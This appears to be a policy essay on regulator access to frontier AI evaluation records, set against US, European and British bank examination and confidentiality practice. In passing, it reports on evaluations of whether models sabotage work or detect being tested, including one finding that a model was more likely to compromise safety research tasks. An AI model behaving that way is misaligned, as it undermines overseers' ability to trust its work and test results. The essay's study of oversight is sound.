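# Regulator access to frontier AI evaluation data and the minimum disclosure needed for verification

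## What does it mean to verify an AI developer's safety claim?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, a developer normally runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Some test whether the model could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer then summarizes the results in a public safety report called a system card, which outsiders mostly cannot check. One proposed remedy is to give a regulator confidential access to enough of the underlying evaluation data to check whether the card is accurate.

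How much disclosure is enough to verify a safety claim depends on the claim. Consider a hypothetical developer that reports its new model completed 20 of 100 hazardous laboratory-planning tasks, below the developer's own limit of 22. That score comes at the end of a long process, and a different decision at almost any earlier point could have raised it by three tasks, enough to exceed the limit.

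### What an evaluation leaves behind

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's safeguards, its honesty, the wellbeing of its users and its alignment, which means roughly whether the model does what its makers intend. The alignment tests examine, among other things, whether the model could sabotage work and whether it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires a separate set of evaluations that measure dangerous capabilities.

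Everything such a test leaves behind makes up the evaluation record. For the invented laboratory tasks, the record would hold:

- the text of all 100 tasks and the guide for marking them
- the exact checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one moment in its training
- the settings: how many attempts the model got, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on
- transcripts of everything the model wrote
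- the grade for each answer, and who or what gave it
- logs of every run, including runs that crashed or that somebody repeated
- the internal reports in which staff discussed what the score meant

The settings matter because of elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a task on one bare attempt may complete it with a better prompt or on the tenth try. A low score can therefore come from a weak model or from too little elicitation, and the score alone does not show which. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can shift even with the arrangement of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

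### How much of it reaches the public

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of what a system card must contain for a reader to properly judge a chemical or biological test. The checklist includes the number of test items, the grading method, the exact model version, the elicitation method, the number of runs, the human scores for comparison, and what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

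Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against that list. These were among the most detailed cards then available, so the results may overstate how much developers usually disclose. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more cards, and seven were met by none. The cards met fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 card met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini card met at most 5 of 19. None of the three cards included an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what finding would overturn its conclusion. Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons without showing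 any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model was recalling facts or planning steps.

Those cards are old by the standards of the field, but the compression continues. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses one sentence to summarise a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. It reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A later section discusses the limits of the alignment tests, but checking what counted as a flag and whether the flags were right requires the transcripts, which are too numerous to include in a system card.

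Other developers publish far less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta's card for Llama 4 mentions expert-designed tests on weapons but doesn't describe their method or scope. In China, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading developers had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested the rest privately, but outsiders can't tell.

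### Disclosing, inspecting and verifying

Three audiences might want more of the record than a card contains. The first is the public, including researchers and journalists. The second is a regulator, a public body with legal powers over the company. The third is a private assessor, an outside organisation (often a nonprofit) that has access by agreement with the company.

Disclosure, inspection and verification are easy to confuse. A developer discloses when it gives information to someone else. An official or assessor inspects by examining the record itself, including material the developer never wrote for outside readers. Verification means gathering enough independent evidence to tell whether the developer's claim about a result or practice is true.

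Even if the invented developer published its 100 tasks, its settings and its score, nobody could tell from that disclosure whether the model really completed 20 tasks. An inspector who read the transcripts of that run would know more, but could still miss another run in which the model completed 26. A regulator might examine all the logs, have some of the tasks run again and conclude that the figure was right, while the public saw none of the evidence. Attestation, a developer's signed statement that something is true, is the weakest of all. It makes a named person answerable for the claim but gives a checker no underlying evidence to examine.

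Much of the record should probably stay out of public view. Publishing some laboratory tasks would teach dangerous skills to people who might misuse them, and once a test is public, its questions can end up in later models' training data, which spoils the test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the card, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise and want private auditors to verify developers' claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They prefer private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for the necessary expertise and agility.

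Private assessors have difficulty with the terms on which developers grant access. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually set these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A regulator with a legal right to the evaluation record would not need to negotiate for it, but would need staff who could interpret it.

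### Why the developer's word may not suffice

In the invented example, the developer picked the 100 tasks, set the limit of 22, decided which runs to report, and wrote the sentence that describes them. It also benefits from a score below the limit, which lets it release its product. None of this implies dishonesty, but it gives the developer many ways to mislead with a true sentence, and an outsider cannot see how far the developer used them.

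Verifying a safety claim involves checking which test runs the developer chose to report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes questions about whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and whether the reported results came from a version other than the released one. It also names the "file-drawer" risk, in which unfavorable evaluations are never disclosed outside the company. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies reporting only tests run with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it might prove once users bypass them. They add that companies have sometimes tried many variants of a model to do well on general ability tests, but they raise this only as a possible future concern for safety tests.

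Elicitation creates a similar problem. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers put too little effort into drawing out their models' abilities, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. The second claim weakens the first, because the post was also written from outside, without the information needed to measure the shortfall. That missing information is still a good reason to want the record.

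The wording of a safety claim also matters. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with earlier cards and competitors' cards. The card included a finding by the UK's AI institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula credits Anthropic with reporting this but objects that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline.

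McCaslin and colleagues cite precedents from other industries, noting that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies with a motive and private records sometimes deceive, but they don't show how often AI developers do so.

Ordinary error is easier to document. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first misstated which portion of a well-known reasoning test the company had used in training. To their credit, both companies corrected their mistakes publicly. But a reader of the original Opus 4.5 card could hardly have caught the mistake, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records.

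### Published claims that readers could not check

The best-documented case concerns one sentence about a staff survey in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. Anthropic reported: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

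METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material, including the survey questions and details of the follow-up with participants. Anthropic had already disclosed that five of the 16 participants at first gave other answers and that it had gone back to them. From the correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) explains that this made the published sentence inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. On the survey form, the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the odds were 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought them negligible.

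No reader of the published sentence could have found the missing answer. Even METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but allowed it without redactions.

The case also separates two questions that the word "verify" tends to blur, whether a reported result is true and whether it shows that the model is safe. METR found that the published evidence did not establish Anthropic's conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In the invented example, an inspector could confirm the score of 20 without knowing whether 22 was a sensible limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature given the state of the science,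 because companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Her objection applies most strongly to broad conclusions such as "the risk is very low", which are much harder to verify than a count of completed tasks.

An accurate score can also hide an important difference between models. OpenAI's card for o3 listed a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. The company had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, as Reed and colleagues recount. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this was not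 concealment. Still, revealing the gap required a new experiment by an organisation that had the test questions.

Outsiders often cannot run that experiment. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, because the results depended on Anthropic's internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or model settings that the company does not offer to customers. Simula adds that similar practices are common among frontier developers, and that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors on some points.

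### Why finance is the usual comparison

Banks, like AI developers, are private firms that take technical risks that outsiders struggle to judge. When a bank fails, it harms people who had no part in its decisions. The records that would show the danger in time, such as loan files and internal risk models, are commercially secret, and some contain customers' private information, so publishing everything was never realistic.

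Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors under controlled terms. Bank supervision goes further than an audit, because officials the bank did not choose oversee it continuously, can demand non-public information, and have discretion over how to act on it. The comparison is limited because banks follow accounting rules when they report a bad loan, while an AI developer largely writes its own test and sets its own pass mark. But bank supervisors have long experience with the practical problem of examining a firm's confidential information closely enough to dispute its claims.

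## How do bank examiners inspect records the public never sees?

Three federal agencies divide the supervision of U.S. banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. All three examine banks in much the same way. The example below follows an examination of a hypothetical national bank that has 2,000 business loans and reports nearly all of them as sound.

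### The legal power to look

An OCC examiner can inspect a bank without its consent and without suspecting that it has broken the law. Under section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller's examiners must examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question people under oath. The Federal Reserve's copy of the section gives them the same power over a bank's affiliates. It also includes an old sanction that allows the Comptroller to publish the examination report, after 90 days' notice, if a bank ignores the Comptroller's recommendations for 120 days.

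An appendix to the OCC's central manual (2019) gives guidance on access to records and on banks that obstruct an examination. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Examiners are therefore in a much stronger position than METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report under terms that let the company veto publication.

### From the request letter to the exit meeting

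Federal law generally requires a full-scope examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. An early edition of the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* defines a full-scope examination as one with enough work, some of it on site, to rate every part of the bank's condition and reach a conclusion about its risks. The FDIC estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that these intervals produce between 1,319 and 1,978 examinations a year of the 1,978 small banks it supervises.

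Before the visit, the examiners send the bank a request letter that lists the records they want. For a community bank, these are usually a list of every loan with its balance, a list of overdue loans, the minutes of board meetings, internal audit reports and the bank's lending policies. In an examination for compliance with consumer-protection law, the examiners next analyse what the bank sent, write a memorandum that sets the scope of the examination, and then hold an entrance meeting with senior management, according to the FDIC's *Overview of the Compliance Examination*.

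Examiners can compare the loan list's total with the bank's accounts, which makes it hard for the bank to leave a bad loan off the list. AI testing has no ready counterpart to this check, because no ledger shows how many times a developer ran an evaluation. An inspector who asked for every run would need another way to tell whether the list was complete.

Examiners read only a sample of the imaginary bank's 2,000 loan files. Suppose the bank has graded 100 of the loans, or 5%, better than they deserve. If the examiners pick 59 files at random, the chance that they miss every misgraded loan is about 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A sample of this size is enough to show that a problem exists, but too small to measure its extent precisely.

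More often examiners choose files by judgment, picking the largest loans, the newest, the overdue ones and loans to the bank's own directors. This finds problems faster if the examiners know where they tend to be, but it gives no reliable estimate for the loans left out.

A loan file typically holds the application, the borrower's financial statements, a valuation of any collateral, the staff memo approving the loan, and the payment history. The examiner reads it, judges how likely the borrower is to repay, and compares that judgment with the bank's own grade. US supervisors label weaker loans, in order of increasing severity, "special mention", "substandard", "doubtful" or "loss". If an examiner moves a loan down this scale, the bank may have to set aside more money against losses, which reduces the profit and capital it reports publicly.

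The loan officer gets a chance to explain the grade. Examiners also interview managers and compare their answers with the minutes and policies. These interviews are usually ordinary conversations, but according to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the agency can open a formal investigation when it needs sworn testimony, or subpoenas for documents held outside the bank. Witnesses who lie under oath may face criminal penalties. The OCC uses these investigations to supplement its examinations, because examiners can usually get the bank's documents without them.

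At the exit meeting, the examiners go through their findings with management. The managers can point out factual errors in the findings and begin to explain how they will fix the remaining problems. The written report then goes to the board of directors.

### The rating and the written findings

The report includes a CAMELS rating. Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* lists the six components as capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Capital absorbs losses, and liquidity is the ability to pay depositors when they want cash. The management score has traditionally covered the board's oversight, pay policies, and the quality of internal controls and audit.

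Examiners score each component from 1, the best, to 5, the worst, and then give the bank an overall score, which is a judgment and need not equal the average of the six. Misgraded loans would probably hurt the imaginary bank's asset score. If nobody inside the bank had noticed them, its management score might suffer too. US agencies rate more than 8,500 institutions this way and treat the ratings as highly confidential, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

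If a problem is serious enough, the examiners also issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank must correct. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) allows one on any of these grounds:

- an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the bank's finances, or to create a material risk of loss for the deposit insurance fund
- an imprudent practice that has already done material financial harm
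- a substantive violation of banking law

Each matter requiring attention covers a single concern. Examiners must state the concern, its cause, its likely consequence, the corrective action they expect, and management's commitment to carry it out. The commitment includes a deadline and the name of the person responsible. If management can't commit during the examination, it must do so within 30 days of receiving the written finding.

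For the imaginary bank, the concern might be that loan officers grade their own loans and nobody checks the grades. The examiners would tell the bank to arrange an independent check but let it decide how. They are not allowed to write "we recommend" or "management should", because such phrases make the correction sound optional.

Examiners then record the bank's progress, normally every quarter, until they can confirm that it has made the correction and that the correction works. If OCC examiners have rated the bank's internal audit department satisfactory and the department has already checked the correction, they must rely substantially on its work. This saves effort, but it is a milder form of letting AI developers grade their own tests. The safeguard is that examiners from outside the bank have already judged the quality of its auditors.

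Examiners must close the matter once they have confirmed the correction, without waiting to see whether it lasts. If the same fault recurs within three years, they label it a repeat.

A "lookback" is an order to search old records for further cases of the same problem. It is the closest thing in bank examination to asking an AI developer for every unreported test run. The OCC reserves lookbacks for situations such as suspected systemic violations, substantial harm to consumers, or widespread fraud or inaccuracy in a bank's records. A senior official must approve each one. The bank normally does the search itself, and examiners can require an independent consultant only in exceptional cases, such as when the bank has tried to hide the problem.

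### Large banks under continuous examination

The OCC keeps dedicated teams on the largest banks, because an annual visit would be a poor way to follow a bank with thousands of staff and businesses in dozens of countries. Each examiner on these teams works on a single bank all year, often from an office there. These resident examiners read the bank's internal management reports, meet its managers regularly, and watch how risks change between formal reviews.

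The formal work consists of targeted examinations, each on one subject, such as commercial property lending or cybersecurity. According to the OCC, examiners send the bank a supervisory letter after each one. Once a year they combine the results in a single report with the CAMELS rating. The OCC applies this continuous supervision to its large and midsize banks and to some large community banks. An older OCC manual, *Examination Planning and Control*, already included continual monitoring and the correction of faults in examining, alongside the on-site visit.

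Examiners also hold larger and riskier banks to a stricter standard. They need less harm to justify a finding, and they look at harm to particular business lines or products, whereas at a community bank they might look only at the whole loan portfolio.

Continuous access probably suits frontier AI developers better than annual visits. A developer can train, test and release several models in a year, so an annual inspector would often be examining decisions the company could no longer easily reverse. But examiners who spend years with one firm may come to share its view of itself.

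### European inspection teams and British hired experts

The euro area deals with that risk by separating daily oversight from detailed inspection. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the area's most significant banking groups, now a little over 110. Each has a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and the national supervisors. An ECB official, who generally comes from outside the bank's home country, coordinates the team and moves on after a few years.

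The joint team monitors the bank throughout the year and assesses its risks annually. The ECB sends a separate on-site inspection team to examine the files in detail. Its leader, the head of mission, coordinates with the joint team but reaches conclusions independently. The inspectors may spend weeks or months on one subject. They copy records, interview staff, discuss a draft with the bank at an exit meeting and write the final report. The joint team then tells the bank what to correct and follows up. The inspectors have no past assessments of the bank to defend, so they should find it easier to contradict the joint team.

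In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can also obtain a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, consulting or law firm, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator sets the questions. It can hire the expert itself or make the firm hire one that the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm pays in both cases. If the firm hires the expert, the contract must allow the expert to communicate directly with the regulator. Companies that provide the firm with services on the matter in question must also help the expert.

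American and euro-area banks also pay for their supervision, but through general fees, while a British firm pays for the particular review it has undergone. The skilled-person report gives a regulator specialist knowledge without a large permanent staff. But an expert who hopes for future work from banks has some reason to be lenient with them, and the regulator depends on what the expert chose to examine and report.

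Under section 166, a private expert does the technical work, but the regulator decides what the report must cover and has a legal right to it. A similar arrangement for AI could reduce the influence that Brundage and colleagues say developers have over outside assessments.

### What examiners may do with a finding

After an examination, the OCC's possible responses range from informal advice to closing the bank. The table draws on the two 2026 manuals.

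| Response | When the OCC may use it | What the bank must do | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too small for a matter requiring attention | Nothing | No |
| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent practice with actual or reasonably expected material financial harm, or a substantive violation of law | Correct the fault | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank has not corrected a financial concern in time | Carry out the agreed corrections | Usually not |
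| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive violation of law, or breach of an earlier order | Obey, or face court action and possible fines | Generally yes |
| Receivership | Capital is nearly gone, or the bank has wilfully violated an order | Give up control | Yes |

The OCC generally moves up the table one step at a time and gives the bank a chance to fix the problem at each stage. It can skip steps, and it moves faster with large or complex banks. When an examination shows that enforcement is necessary, the OCC tries to present a proposed action to the bank within 180 days of the start of the examination. Banks may not reveal confidential actions to outsiders except as the OCC's rules allow.

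### Why discretion goes with access

Examiners who can read all of a bank's records will see many early, ambiguous signs of trouble. A gap in a loan file or an evasive answer from a loan officer rarely proves the bank has broken a rule. If examiners could respond only with a public order, they would have to ignore most of what they saw or risk frightening depositors over a fault the bank could fix in a month. Bankers would also have more reason to hand over as little as possible.

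In the Federal Register, the OCC and FDIC defend matters requiring attention on similar grounds. They derive the practice from "visitorial powers", the government's old right to inspect the corporations it oversees. They argue that these powers help examiners raise concerns before a bank violates the law or engages in an unsafe practice. Examiners wrote such findings long before Congress gave the agencies full enforcement powers. Instructions from 1951 already described the comments on these matters as one of the most important sections of the examination report.

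The agencies also refused to set a numerical threshold for "material" harm or to make examiners calculate its probability. They reasoned that such numbers would rest on subjective assumptions and give a false sense of precision. Examiners must use objective facts and sound reasoning and explain their basis to the bank, which can appeal.

Critics object that examiners' discretion can become a way of making rules in private. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complains that this discretion had extended into areas with little or no connection to a bank's health, and that informal findings often operate as "de facto mandates". A commenter argued to the agencies that heavy use of matters requiring attention had moved decisions from public rulemaking to confidential dealings with individual banks. Discretion can also make examiners too lenient. In *Banker's Thumb*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta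 contrast the stern bank examiner of an old O. Henry story with examiners' reputation since the 2008 crisis for having helped banks overexpand and take risks.

### How US practice changed in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have recently sided with the critics who wanted less discretion. In March 2025 the OCC removed references to reputation risk from the current edition of its *Bank Supervision Process* (2018). That October, according to Reg Report's *OCC addresses exam procedures for community banks* (2025), it announced that it would end fixed examination requirements for community banks. The change took effect on January 1, 2026, but the legal duty to examine these banks remains. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* explains that the change removed only mandatory activities that no statute or regulation required.

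In February 2026 the Comptroller told bank chief executives that the OCC was reviewing its outstanding matters requiring attention to ensure they concerned material financial risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). In May the agencies proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. According to the FDIC (2026), the proposal would keep the basic framework but change the definitions and evaluation factors. The overall rating would give less weight to management and more to financial measures.

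The largest change came on August 27, 2026, when the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule that takes effect on November 2. It gives the first binding regulatory definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions. The practice must be imprudent, and it must have caused material financial harm, be likely to cause such harm, or be likely to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule also limits when examiners may issue matters requiring attention. The OCC put its new manuals into force the same day, including its manual on matters requiring attention, which it had never published (OCC, 2026).

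Opponents of the rule told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, and that examiners would now have to wait too long. The agencies answered that this did not match their supervisory experience. They also argued that examiners could have used the new standard to challenge Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, over its exposure to rising interest rates, because a large rise was reasonably foreseeable in 2022. That is easier to say in hindsight, since an examiner at the time would have had to persuade both the bank and the agency that the danger was more than speculative.

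The same dispute would arise in AI oversight, probably in a sharper form. Many of the problems an inspector could find in evaluation records would be process weaknesses, such as missing logs, poor elicitation or an unexplained repeat run. Under the new banking standard, most of these would lead only to an observation, which the firm may ignore. False records are an exception, because the agencies count a violation of law as substantive if it has more than a minimal effect on the accuracy of a bank's books and records. One example they cite is an inaccurate financial report submitted to the regulator. An AI regulator that borrowed the banking standard would therefore need developers to have a separate legal duty to keep complete and accurate test records. Otherwise, its inspectors could see that a developer's evidence was poor but have no power to make the developer improve it.

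Examiners still have some discretion. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) advises banks to keep tracking observations even though they no longer have to act on them, because examiners can still consider the underlying weaknesses in a CAMELS rating. The Federal Reserve adopted comparable limits in April 2026, but only as guidance, which is easier to withdraw than a rule. State supervisors have not changed their approach, so a state examiner may still write a formal finding where a federal examiner would record only an observation.

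## How is bank examination kept confidential, and how well has it worked?

After an examination, the report on the imaginary bank's misgraded loans goes to the bank's directors and very few other people. Depositors, shareholders, journalists and rival banks cannot read it. Several rules, statutes and court decisions keep it secret, and each blocks a different way it could get out.

### Who owns the report

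Under its current rule, the OCC owns "non-public OCC information", which includes supervisory letters, enforcement papers and examination reports, even the copy of the report in the bank's own files. A bank generally needs the OCC's approval before it shows any of this to outsiders, according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026). The exceptions cover the bank's directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, and some consultants. They don't cover a company considering buying the bank, although a buyer would have good reason to ask about 100 misgraded loans.

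Most of this material is confidential supervisory information, the legal category for what supervisors collect and write about a bank. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve protect theirs in broadly the same way. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026) says that a bank that wants to share the FDIC's findings must write to the agency and show good cause, and that the FDIC answers within 20 working days. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026) adds that the FDIC has often refused, even when disclosure might have helped sell a troubled bank.

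Whether a document is confidential can depend on whose copy it is. For example, under rule changes proposed by the OCC (2026), a bank could share a business plan stored on its own computer, but any copy it gave to examiners would be confidential supervisory information. The same arrangement would suit AI evaluation records, because a developer could publish its own transcripts while the regulator kept its copies secret.

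### Information requests and lawsuits

A journalist could ask the OCC for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 8 covers information "contained in or related to" certain reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. It covers all such records, so the OCC doesn't have to prove that the bank is fragile. Since 2016 an agency has also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects before it can withhold a record, but candid supervision is one such interest. Exemption 5, which covers privileged internal memos, can also protect the examiners' own deliberations.

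If a bank's shareholders sue its managers and demand the examination report as evidence, the OCC can invoke the bank examination privilege, a doctrine that judges developed. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it. It protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. Judges weigh how relevant the document is, whether the same evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the case is, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future.

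The bank has secrets of its own, such as its lawyers' memo estimating what the misgraded loans could cost it in court. A client who shows legal advice to an outsider normally loses the right to keep it from opponents. Section 1828(x) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2006, lets a bank give privileged papers to a banking agency during supervision and keep the privilege against everyone else. The bank can therefore show examiners the memo and still withhold it from the shareholders' lawyers.

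This section covers only submissions to banking authorities, so an AI developer that shared a legal memo with a new regulator could not rely on it. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let a company waive privilege for the government alone unless a statute allows it. Developers' lawyers probably advise on many of the internal reports an AI inspector would want, so an AI law would need a similar clause.

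### Penalties for leaks

An examiner who reveals a bank's borrowers or their collateral without authority can go to prison for up to a year. So can a federal employee who unlawfully discloses trade secrets. The OCC's current rule also suggests that people who misuse its information may face prosecution under 18 U.S.C. § 641, a law against stealing government property.

Confidential supervisory information can leak to banks as well as to the press. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had once worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained confidential supervisory papers from a former colleague there. Both men later pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's state regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator that hired staff from AI developers, and lost staff to them, would face the same risk.

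### How the agencies proposed to loosen the rules in 2026

The banking agencies now think some of this secrecy goes too far. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed the first significant revision of its disclosure rules in about 30 years. The proposal, *Disclosure of Information* (2026), would let a bank share supervisory findings for a business purpose with its main service providers and some potential merger partners, among others. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

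The OCC followed in August with a proposal that lists six situations in which disclosure is permitted. One allows a bank to brief a candidate for a senior executive job, but only one candidate at a time and with the board's approval. Another lets trade associations combine anonymised information from several banks. Service providers would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement for their work. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) predicts that this condition will make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants or auditors.

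Neither proposal would let the public read a current examination. The main concession to outsiders is that the OCC would stop withholding records at least 25 years old, unless an exemption applied and it had good cause to refuse. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will no longer apply.

The OCC also wants to drop its reference to section 641. It argues that recent court decisions cast doubt on how far that law covers leaked supervisory information, and that the threat of prosecution discourages banks from making lawful disclosures. It could still refer an extraordinary case to prosecutors. The FDIC extended its comment period to October 5, the day the OCC's closed (FDIC, *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period*, 2026). *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026) still described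 the OCC's plan as a proposal later that month.

By contrast, the agencies moved to tighten data security after a 2025 breach of the OCC's email. In July 2026 they promised to limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination data, for example by reading it at the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They also promised to notify banks of a compromise within 72 hours. The law professor Julie Andersen Hill said in American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks* that banks will not be able to sue to enforce the pledge.

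### What the public can see anyway

Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a bank's condition:

- Every insured bank files a quarterly financial report, known as a call report, which shows its assets, deposits, income and overdue loans.
- The Federal Reserve publishes stress-test results for the largest banks, with its own estimate of how much each would lose in a severe recession.
- Final enforcement orders are public under 12 U.S.C. § 1818(u), although an agency may delay one that would seriously threaten a bank's safety.
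- Examiners publish evaluations of how well banks serve their local communities, including poorer neighbourhoods.

Banks listed on a stock exchange also publish audited accounts. The public gets many of the numbers that examiners start from, but not the examiners' opinion of them. AI developers publish nothing comparable to a call report, in which thousands of banks answer the same questions by the same rules every quarter. If an AI regulator kept its findings secret, the public would have much less other information to rely on.

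### The arguments over secrecy

One of the OCC's two main reasons for confidentiality is candour. Managers will say less if they expect to see an awkward admission in the newspaper, and examiners may soften criticism that could hurt the bank if it became public. Confidentiality matters most for what a bank volunteers, such as its doubts about a new business, which are often the most useful thing an examiner hears.

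The other reason is the danger of bank runs, for which there is some historical evidence. In August 1932 the clerk of the House of Representatives began releasing the names of banks that had borrowed from a federal rescue agency. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (Anbil, 2018) found that the banks named in newspapers lost about 5 to 7% more of their deposits than borrowers that newspapers did not name.

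Publication does not always cause panic, though. In 2009, US supervisors published stress-test results for 19 of the largest financial firms and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so in capital, and no run followed. But the Treasury had promised capital to any firm that could not raise it privately, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when supervisors publish bad results without such a promise.

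Critics reply that secrecy protects the supervisors too, because outsiders can't tell if examiners miss a problem, or see it and do nothing. The OCC partly concedes this in its proposal, which describes the current rules as a hindrance to government accountability. Secrecy also shields weak banks, since a bank with a poor CAMELS rating can keep selling shares and taking large deposits from people who might have stayed away had they known.

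Defenders of confidentiality can point to the call reports and public orders, but an order usually comes late. A narrower remedy is to keep current findings secret and release them after some years or after the bank fails. That would discipline supervisors without frightening current depositors, but it would not help people who lost money in the meantime.

The argument that secrecy encourages candour with examiners applies well to AI. AI records also contain hazardous material, which bank files mostly lack, and this is a further reason for secrecy. The argument that secrecy prevents runs applies poorly, because an AI developer's customers have no deposits to withdraw.

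### What examination adds

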